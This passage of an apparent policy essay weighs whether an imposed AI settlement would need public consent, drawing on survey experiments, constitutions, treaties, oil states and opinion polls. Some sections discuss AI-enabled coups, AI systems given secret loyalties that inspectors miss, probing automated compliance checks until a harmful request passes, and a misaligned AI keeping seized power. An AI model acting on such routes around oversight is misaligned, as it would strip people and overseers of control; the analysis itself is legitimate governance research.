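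Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to last. That is plausible, but their experiment measured which rules people wanted beforehand, not what people would do under rules they had opposed.

### Decisions made with AI

Several experiments have tested whether people accept decisions that AI systems help to make. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, gave 1,205 Germans a description of how officials would choose sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI system did. The regional authority had the final word in both. Respondents rated the council 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale for letting people take part. Their ratings of the two versions did not differ detectably on fairness, on how well the process would achieve its goals, or on acceptance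 of the decision.

People's existing views on wind power mattered much more. Respondents who were one point more favourable to it rated the decision nearly 0.9 points higher, while the choice between council and AI changed the rating by about 0.06. The researchers couldn't assign views on wind power at random, so the comparison is rougher than a true experiment, but it fits the Swedish pattern.

Half the respondents also read a statement by the economics minister that presented energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. The statement did not detectably increase acceptance of the AI-assisted process. The survey ran in the summer of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so many people probably already regarded energy as a security matter. Still, the result does not support the idea that talking about a threat can make up for a missing procedure.

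Two of the same researchers had earlier asked 572 members of a German online panel, which was not nationally representative, who should divide up the EU's budget. Respondents rated an AI system deciding alone about 0.5 points below EU politicians for letting citizens take part, and about 0.35 points below them for both fairness and the acceptability of the decision. When the AI only made suggestions and politicians chose among them, respondents rated the process as fair as the existing one, but less open to citizens. The politicians set a low standard for participation, scoring just 1.9 out of 5.

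Together, the two studies suggest that people want a human to make the final decision but don't much mind who drafts it. They might therefore find it acceptable for a superintelligence to work out every policy and an official to sign each one, even if the official could not understand them.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to directly help people on the losing side of a decision. Their 181 online participants considered contentious topics such as a higher minimum wage and the use of race and gender in hiring. Some gave a long spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Some used a display that showed where other people stood and played recordings of them describing the experiences behind their views. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display reported more trust, more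 understanding of others and a stronger sense that the decisions were legitimate. The display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed, and it sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

This is the best evidence here that something other than winning can lead the losing side to accept a decision, although the sample was small and the participants gave up nothing by approving. The display gave participants no more influence, so a company could use a similar one to present decisions it had already made.

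### What carries over to a permanent, worldwide decision

Nearly all these experiments measured what people said about a decision shortly after they heard about it. The Swedish students gave up at most a share in a class party. The participants were mostly students, online panel members and citizens of rich democracies, who have long experience of losing votes without terrible consequences. The surveys that covered China, India, Brazil and South Africa asked about preferences and confidence, so we learn little from them about how people there would behave after losing.

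The Swedish finding that results matter most is the most likely to carry over, because similar patterns appear in other countries and on other subjects. This helps the company's case, since a great many people may accept its settlement without caring how it began if it brings cures and prosperity. But the students knew exactly what they had won or lost, and people living under a superintelligence might not, as Rost warned.

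The weak effect of procedure in Sweden is less informative about the company, because almost all the experiments there compared procedures that a democracy might use. It makes sense that people don't much mind whether the council or a referendum decides about school dress, but they might still mind if a private company decided for the whole world without asking anyone. The Brown experiment is closer to what the company did, because the computer overruled people who had just voted. In that experiment, the procedure had a large effect on those who agreed with the rule.

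No participants in these experiments were told that a decision could never be reversed. If people accept losing a fair vote partly because they hope to win the next one, they would be less willing to accept the result of a vote that permanently settled who controls AI than that of an ordinary vote, however well it was run.

Experimenters also report averages over individuals, but whether a ban lasts depends on the few governments and firms able to break it. Suppose ten governments could each rebuild a forbidden project in secret, and each has an independent 90% chance of complying with an imposed ban. All ten would comply about 35% of the time. If a fair negotiation raised each government's chance to 95%, an increase that would count as a small effect in a survey experiment, all ten would comply about 60% of the time.

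## The historical record of imposed and agreed settlements

The historical record shows whether constitutions, peace accords and treaties lasted for decades, which an experimenter can't wait to see. But unlike in an experiment, nobody chose at random which settlements to negotiate and which to impose. Factions that already trust one another find it easier to let everyone take part, and they might have kept the peace anyway. Foreign powers often impose settlements on countries where few settlements of any kind would have lasted. Simply comparing negotiated and imposed settlements will therefore overstate how much agreement helps.

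### Constitutions

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutional systems that began in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They estimated that half of all constitutions ended by the age of 18, or 19 in their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. Their survival model estimates how much each circumstance changes the yearly risk that a constitution ends, holding the others constant. A recent coup, for example, roughly doubles the risk.

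Public approval, through a referendum or a specially elected assembly, seemed to help constitutions last only in democracies. In a country that scored zero on the democracy scale used by Elkins and colleagues, it was associated with a 41% higher risk of the constitution ending, and each extra point of democracy cut that risk ratio by about 9%. They explain that a dictator's referendum doesn't make anyone think his constitution legitimate. But the 9% figure is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and they warn against relying on such results because they had to fill in missing data. In *The Citizen as Founder*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount also found only limited support for the hope that public ratification makes constitutions last.

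Ease of amendment mattered far more. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend. If the same holds for AI, a settlement that nobody can revise would be fragile even if everyone agreed to it at the start.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* identifies 107 military occupations since 1816 and 42 constitutions that came out of them. These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general, and half of the few that outlived the occupation fell within two years of its end. The proposed explanation is that no outside body enforces an ordinary constitution, so citizens and politicians have to resist a ruler who breaks it, and each of them will take that risk only if they expect others to join in. On this account, people are less likely to unite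 in defending a text written by foreigners, and those who have watched an occupier enforce it may never learn to do so themselves.

That is plausible, but in the 2007 model drafting under occupation raised the risk by only 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from war, poverty and internal division, although there are too few cases to rule out a substantial effect of occupation.

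Controlling for measured circumstances doesn't rule out the influence of unmeasured ones. Rival leaders may invite the public to help draft a settlement because they have already agreed privately to share power, and that agreement may be why the settlement lasts. *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer, 2018) makes a related argument, that cooperation among political elites does more for democracy than mass participation in the drafting. If something similar holds for AI, a deal among the leading governments and firms would do more to preserve a settlement than a worldwide vote.

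### Peace accords and ceasefires

Nilsson (2012), in *Anchoring the Peace*, asked whether peace accords last longer when they include civil society, such as churches, trade unions and women's organisations. According to a summary from the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, she examined 83 accords from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and found that the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories was 64% lower for the 28 accords whose text gave such groups a part in drafting the agreement or carrying it out. For an accord that otherwise had a 20% chance of collapsing each year, a reduction of that size would raise the chance of lasting five years from about 33% to about 69%.

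Nilsson controlled for economic development and for the length and intensity of the war. It was harder to control for whether the leaders meant to keep their word, and leaders who did had less to fear from including churches and unions. Most of the 28 accords also included political parties, so it is hard to tell which group made the difference. Her measure of success also ignores fighting by anyone who didn't sign, while a halt to AI development could fail because of a single country outside it. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, cites another of her findings, that deals signed by every rebel group don't necessarily last.

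Outside enforcement can also help settlements last. Caplan reports Virginia Page Fortna's estimate that UN peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by about half in the decade after the Cold War. Peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, so the result probably isn't explained by their being sent to easy ones. However, they usually go with the warring parties' permission, so the parties have accepted this enforcement.

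Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail, whatever rewards and penalties the agreement contained. They argue that a ceasefire lasts if its terms match what each side could expect to gain by fighting on. When one side is winning consistently, both know roughly what those terms are. When outsiders stop the war early, one side may still think it can do better by fighting.

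But outsiders may press hardest in the wars that are hardest to end. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) tried to address this by matching ceasefires from 1914 to 2001, comparing the most similar cases with and without pressure. Diplomatic pressure was still associated with breakdown, and economic pressure made no long-run difference, but military pressure was associated with longer peace. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences between cases, so this isn't proof. It does suggest that pressure fails when it requires little commitment from outsiders, and that an imposed peace can hold if whoever imposed it is willing to keep committing resources to it.

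### Governments installed from abroad

*Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, examines seventy twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power replaced another country's government. Sponsoring elections was not enough to produce democracy. Interveners had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Such a country might well have become democratic by itself, so the intervention deserves less credit for the successes than it usually gets, and perhaps less blame for the failures. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that weak and poor states are both the most exposed to imposed regime change and the least likely to become democracies after it.

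Democracy is a different test from durability, since a dictatorship can last a long time. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) addresses durability more directly, using two centuries of cases, and finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40% of the states that underwent imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. That figure alone doesn't show how many of them were already heading for civil war.

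### The nuclear order

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first, and it refused to lose its veto. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union's own crash programme, while the Americans temporarily kept their weapons and permanently kept their knowledge of how to build them.

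The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan therefore lacked the consent of the government most able to wreck it. It was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Some people at the time, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The company in the running case does something close to this, with far better tools than the United States' nine bombs.

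The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, was an unequal bargain. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they kept a right to civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join, and all three built bombs.

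Most other governments did join, because the treaty gave them something they wanted. A country's best protection against a neighbour's bomb may be that the neighbour has renounced it as well. Some relied on American protection, and some gave in to pressure, as South Korea did when it dropped a secret weapons programme in the 1970s. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, but only nine have them today. The treaty's share of the credit is uncertain, since governments that never wanted a bomb found it easy to sign.

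The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether and for how long to extend it. That gave countries without nuclear weapons leverage over the five recognized nuclear powers. In 1995 more than a hundred governments backed an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In exchange, the five promised a treaty banning nuclear tests and support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist. The countries without nuclear weapons can no longer bargain over the treaty's renewal.

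Many non-nuclear states turned to a separate treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons that 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It came into force in 2021 and has more than seventy members. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and the ban has not eliminated any warheads.

The older treaty was in poor condition by 2026. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. In June 2025, soon after the inspection agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Resentment of the unequal bargain has considerably reduced goodwill toward the older treaty, but about 190 states remain members, and only North Korea, in 2003, has ever announced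 its withdrawal.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had to halve their use, and developing countries got ten extra years. China and India stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the substitutes. Both expected to make many refrigerators, so together they could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

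In London in 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs and to create a fund that would cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund offered up to $240 million over its first three years, a third of which depended on China and India joining the treaty. Rich and developing countries got seven seats each on its committee. If the committee couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority that included most members of each group. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave both countries another reason to join.

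Every member of the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its fund to help developing countries comply has received more than $4 billion. The world has phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratification, which fits the finding that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. When Russia and several of its neighbours missed their deadlines in the 1990s, the other members mostly responded with money and a new timetable.

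Developing countries now want a comparable fund for AI capacity, but the ozone treaty was an easier case. Few firms made CFCs, the largest of them, DuPont, came to support the controls, and substitutes were on the way. No government thought its security depended on having better refrigeration technology than its rivals. China and India gained their influence because they could undermine the treaty's results, and that lesson probably carries over to AI. A country with no prospect of building advanced AI has much less to bargain with.

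### Imposed orders that lasted and agreed ones that failed

Japan's constitution is a famous example of an imposed settlement that worked. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur gave his staff a week to write a draft, which they presented to a shocked Japanese government as the basis of the new constitution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton noted in *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008) that the document remained formally unchanged 62 years later, and Japan still lives under it.

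*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* describes the drafting of Japan's postwar constitution as closer to collusion than to imposition. Japanese officials got rid of a clause giving the state ultimate ownership of all land, and they won a second chamber of parliament. Both governments hid the American authorship, and a newly elected parliament debated the text and made small changes. Afterwards conservatives wanted to drop the clause renouncing war and Socialists wanted to change the economic system, but neither side had the votes, and both preferred the existing document to the risk of a new one.

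West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 began with instructions from the American, British and French military governors. The heads of the German states refused to call the document a constitution, because that might make the country's division permanent, and they avoided a referendum. State parliaments chose the drafters and later ratified the text; only Bavaria's voted against it. In a 1959 survey by the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba, 7% of West Germans named their political institutions as a source of national pride, compared with 85% of Americans. By 1978 the West German figure had risen to 31%, probably more because of two decades of prosperity than because of how the Basic Law was drafted. Germany has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times and kept it after reunification.

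These are good examples of consent given after the fact. People could reject the parties that supported the settlement or amend the settlement itself, and they mostly kept it. Both countries were also industrialised, homogeneous and experienced with parliaments, the conditions under which Monten and Downes expect success.

The American constitution also had a doubtful start, since the delegates in Philadelphia were authorized only to revise the Articles of Confederation. In The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton list inclusion, specificity and flexibility as the qualities that make constitutions last. They grant that the American one, the oldest still in force, falls short on all three.

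Agreement at the start has often failed to protect a settlement. Thailand wrote its 1997 constitution after wide public consultation, but few people resisted when the army abolished it in 2006. Eritrea consulted its citizens at length in the 1990s but never put the resulting constitution into effect. In Uganda, Devra Moehler found that citizens who had taken part in making the constitution were no more likely to support it than those who hadn't.

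The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most worrying example for AI. Its members consented to it freely, and the Soviet Union helped to write it, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from one of its plants killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

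### What carries over to AI

Most of these settlements let people leave. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice, and a country can replace its constitution. Such settlements last when the people who could leave prefer to stay, so a stake for the losers and a workable way to change the rules seem to matter more than how the settlement began. The same should be true of any AI treaty that states can leave. It is only partly true of the company in the running case, which lets nobody leave, so its settlement could last even if nobody preferred it.

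The standard for success is much higher for AI. Having nine nuclear powers instead of 25 looks like an achievement, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if nine countries broke it, and might fail if only one did. Some countries broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some broke the Biological Weapons Convention. People who put outcomes first can reasonably conclude that voluntary agreement is too weak to maintain such a ban. The Baruch Plan gives them some support, but it also shows the danger of trying to bind a strong rival to terms it regards as a permanent defeat.

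States can evade either kind of settlement. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while it worked on a bomb, mainly at sites it hadn't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned how much it had missed only after the Gulf War of 1991, and it has since asked members for wider access. Violations of the ozone treaty are easier to detect because CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them. Even so, scientists did not report until 2018 that emissions of one banned type had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the government cracked down.

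A training run leaves no such trace. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could watch both much as they watch uranium enrichment. But anyone can copy a finished model, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so verification would probably work best on the biggest projects and get harder over time. Inspectors would also need permission from the governments whose territory they enter, which an imposed ban would have to do without or obtain by threats.

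Enforcement has always needed many people. An occupier needs soldiers and local officials, and a treaty needs inspectors and customs officers. Many imposed constitutions collapsed soon after the soldiers went home, and Pechenkina's results suggest that military pressure works where cheaper kinds fail. Human enforcers get tired, cost money and sometimes refuse orders, which has given those who impose settlements a reason to win consent or limited how long they could go without it. If AI replaced the human enforcers, that limit might disappear, and the historical record would be a much weaker guide to how long an imposed settlement could last.

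## Whether AI enforcement would remove the practical need for consent

Human enforcers have sometimes brought down the people who relied on them. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to take power, but the commandos who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI does the enforcing, the company in the running case may never need the agreement of commandos or anyone else.

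### Whom rulers depend on

In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), Hume asked why large populations obey small governments when the population is always stronger. He answered that rulers have only opinion to support them. An emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Part of this opinion is a belief that the government is useful and as good as any likely replacement. Hume thought a government was very secure if most people held that belief, or if only those with weapons did.

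Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a ruler whose armed staff share his interests against a defenceless population can drop even the pretence of having a right to rule it, although he still needs some way to keep the staff obedient. Under the classical argument, then, rulers need the consent only of enough people to control the rest.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) points out that soldiers can overthrow a dictator themselves or not defend him against an uprising, so he needs their protection but also has reason to fear them.

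Rulers also need money. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called paying taxes "quasi-voluntary compliance" because taxpayers choose to pay but know the state may punish them if they don't. They pay more readily if they trust the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and expect other people to pay too. A ruler who loses that trust must send collectors after everyone, which costs far more. Levi's argument explains why rulers who needed revenue often gave taxpayers something in return, sometimes including a say in government.

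### Oil states

A government funded by oil can do without most of its taxpayers, so oil states are the nearest existing test of what happens when rulers need their people less. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic governments. In a 2004 study of developing countries between 1960 and 1999, Benjamin Smith found that regimes with oil wealth lasted longer, even after accounting for how much they repressed people.

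Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and autocracy in 2011. They compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found that oil didn't make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's political effect depends on who receives the money, and the effect of AI profits might too.

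Losing bargaining power doesn't necessarily make people poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI taxes to an oil state, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending but did not offer an elected parliament.

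A ruler with oil money still depends on some people, though. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's production, and the following February his army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Bahrain's rulers survived the 2011 uprising partly because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help them. The Shah had plenty of money but still needed Iranians to pump the oil and serve in the army, while an automated state might not need people for either job.

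### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The systems' builders could give them a secret loyalty that inspectors miss, so that an army would seem to obey its government until it disobeyed. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves and use its advantage in planning, weapons and hacking. In each case, the plotters would need far fewer human accomplices than in past coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator already in power could entrench himself by having loyal AI perform the main functions of the state.

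Even partial automation reduces the number of loyal people a regime needs to survive, as a reader commenting on Roff's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) observed. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers, roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, says that 20 people using the Pentagon's video-analysis system can now do what once took 2,000. The same hundredfold saving would have cut the East German total to about 2,700. This overstates what today's systems could do, because analysing video is much easier to automate than recruiting a dissident's brother as an informer, but even a small part of that saving would matter.

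Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the US Department of Justice, is mostly concerned with officials. American presidents have never fully controlled the government, because no one can supervise nearly three million employees, and officials who dislike an order can delay it or misread it. He describes a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts, which would check every government memo against what the president would probably want. It could even supply an opinion on wetland permits for a president who had never thought about them. In 2025 the administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked them, among other things, to pledge loyalty. He thinks all this is possible with current tools or ones only a few years away, and that the limits on presidential control it would remove may be "a feature, not a bug".

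Rulers might also stop needing workers, even if nobody plans a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who called this process gradual disempowerment in 2025, argue that economies and states have served people's interests largely because they couldn't run without people. As AI does more of the work, governments draw less of their revenue from wages and have less reason to care whether citizens are healthy, educated or content. Anyone who keeps humans involved loses ground to competitors who don't. AI also begins to produce most of the culture through which people might otherwise notice the problem and organise against it.

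*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this argument about the state but rejects its conclusion that everyone loses power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income goes to capital owners, and the few dozen people who run the leading governments and companies can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose control. The paper's rough guess is that a future in which aligned AI disempowers everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This may reassure people who worry that humans will lose all influence, but it doesn't help anyone outside those few dozen.

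*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no person can do too much damage. Suppose the head of a government laboratory controls the first superintelligence and refuses to hand it over. Congress can pass a law and the president can send troops, but the system defeats the troops. After that, democracy survives only if the person in control allows it to, whether the laboratory is American or Chinese. The essay makes exceptions for slow progress, in which many people hold advanced AI and no new generation can overpower all the copies of the last one, and for a superintelligence that itself protects democracy.

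### How far the durability argument goes

Suppose a ruler wants only to stay in power and get richer. Let *w* be what he gains when people work and pay taxes willingly, *p* what he saves on policing, and *k* what he loses by sharing power with them. He seeks their consent if *w* + *p* is greater than *k*. If *w* is 60, *p* is 30 and *k* is 50, sharing power leaves him 40 better off. If automation cuts *w* to 5 and *p* to 3, sharing power leaves him 42 worse off. He might still give people money, which costs him little once AI has made him rich, but he has no selfish reason to give them power.

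The argument that a settlement needs consent to last therefore depends on whether AI can enforce it. The argument is strong before such enforcement exists, because anyone who imposes a settlement must keep millions of people cooperating with it, but weak afterward. Someone who objected to the company's rule only because it wouldn't last would then have no objection, even to a stable tyranny. An instrumentalist could still object if life under the tyranny were bad, and the objection to domination applies whether or not the settlement lasts.

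Until its system can enforce a settlement alone, the company needs engineers, suppliers of chips and electricity, and the tolerance of at least one government. These people and institutions can demand conditions now that they couldn't enforce later. The argument therefore gives citizens who want a say a reason to seek it while they still have something to withhold. It also gives a developer who doesn't want to share power a reason to hurry through the same period.

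Concentrated power isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the means of correcting it would fail. The replies to the enforcement argument mostly propose means of correction that might work.

### Rivals and resistance

Several companies and hostile governments are developing advanced AI at once, so perhaps none will get far enough ahead to rule unopposed. Overwhelming force doesn't guarantee control either, as the United States learned in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. But American soldiers were dying in those wars, and voters grew tired of the fighting. *Democracy and Robots* (Gartzke, 2020) suggests that automation could reduce both the cost and the casualties of occupying a country, and that a second colonial era may follow.

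Automated armies have a weakness that human ones lack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a successful cyberattack could give the attacker command of them, not merely disable them. A ruler who relies on machines must therefore fear rivals who are better at hacking, but this gives his subjects no power over him. Rivalry between governments used to help ordinary people partly because governments at war needed them as workers and soldiers, and it will help them less if governments compete by automating. Several AI-enforced dictatorships might deter one another for a very long time.

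Resistance could come before AI enforcement is ready. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as spectators. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and more recently hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' strike over AI. People who lose good professional jobs may also organise better than the Luddites did. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence may disrupt society before superintelligence does. If so, a company known to be planning an imposed settlement might face strikes and sabotage before it was ready, as well as the hurried rival projects that Critch warned of.

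This is a good reason not to plan one. But the British government sent some 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed in use. The resistance Jedlička describes is most likely to succeed before a ruler has an AI security force. He fairly objects that Kulveit and colleagues only assume such a force would hold off a revolution, but he gives little reason to think it couldn't.

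*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because their laws rely on threats of punishment, which don't deter AI agents, and because automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. The argument assumes that the state can't align its agents. If it can, it doesn't need to threaten them, and the angry citizens face AI police that never sympathise with them.

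*Liberalism Forever* replies more broadly that liberal societies have outlived many predictions of crisis because markets and democratic institutions kept correcting their course. That record is evidence against confident forecasts of permanent tyranny. But the corrections came from voters, strikers, judges and officials whom rulers needed, and the dispute is about whether rulers will still need them.

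### Whether the enforcing AI would refuse

The commandos in Moscow refused to attack, and developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with coups and audits for secret loyalties. Governments that buy such systems may not want these rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls weapons that can refuse orders a "non-starter", because armies want machines that extend their will, and armies that intend to break the law won't buy machines that refuse to do so. The supplier can try to set limits instead. In an interview with Persuasion, the former White House adviser Dean Ball describes a contract in which Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human intervention. The Trump administration expanded the contract in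 July 2025 with nearly the same restrictions, but a senior official began reviewing such contracts that autumn.

A ruler can also find orders that the system accepts. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models an autocrat who inherits a government with automated compliance checks and tries different versions of an action until some pass, weakening democracy through a series of formally correct steps. If 1% of harmful requests got through and he could make 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%. Human officials make such mistakes too, but unlike a system that judges each request separately, they can notice the pattern and tell a journalist.

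The most reliable refusal would come from a superintelligence that protected democracy and wouldn't let anyone change that goal. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* points out that nobody could then correct a mistake in how the system's makers had defined the goal. Somebody would have to choose that definition during training, ideally under laws that opened the process to public audit. People living under such a system might keep their rights, but only because of its training, not because they could withhold anything it needed.

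AI systems could also refuse for worse reasons. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI must trust it completely, since he can hardly use humans to check it while he is overthrowing them. That would make it easy for a misaligned system to keep the power for itself. A plotter who understood this would have a selfish reason to keep some humans involved, and those humans would again have power over him.

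### Consent as a source of information

People who can complain, strike and vote tell their rulers what is going wrong, and rulers who frighten them into silence can make terrible mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI that watched every field and warehouse would have detected the false reports, so better surveillance could supply some of the information that rulers now get by governing with consent.

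But false reports were only part of the problem. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the policy. Mao dismissed him and continued it, and most of the deaths came later. A truthful AI adviser would have had no more success than Peng if Mao could ignore it. Elections let people act on what they know even when the ruler won't.

A commenter on *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* thinks a superintelligence could steer public opinion without breaking a law. A ruler who used one this way could learn from voters' approval only that the steering had worked. A ruler who wants to avoid mistakes therefore has a reason to leave people's opinions alone and let them remove him, but one who cares only about staying in power does not, because a settlement that nobody can overthrow will survive his mistakes.

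## Opinion surveys and citizen panels on how AI should be decided

Citizens who want a say in how the transition to advanced AI is settled have the most leverage while developers still need them. Opinion polls and citizen panels are the best records of what those citizens would ask for. A poll puts short questions to a large sample, while a panel gives a smaller group time to learn about a subject and discuss it. Neither provides a democratic mandate, since the organisers choose who takes part and nobody has to act on the answers. But they can show whether AI decision-makers are going against public opinion.

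### What Americans say they want

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about its speed, and 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the same week Quinnipiac University offered about 1,200 adults four options for what AI companies should do. Of these adults, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

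*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that in the Wall Street Journal's autumn poll, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The 63% is hard to interpret, because people can dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll opposed having AI data centres in their own communities, and the pollster mentioned noise and energy use among their concerns, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

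The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports an online poll of 2,064 American adults, which the London research firm Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. In the poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share who thought it almost certain was the same on the left and the right. Asked what should happen next, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue, and 22% didn't know. Current and former Anthropic employees had just been in the news warning that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised the numbers.

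Many people want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so well. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In an earlier Fox poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Both views can be reasonable, but anyone who holds both will have trouble naming an institution that should decide.

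### The Statement on Superintelligence and its poll

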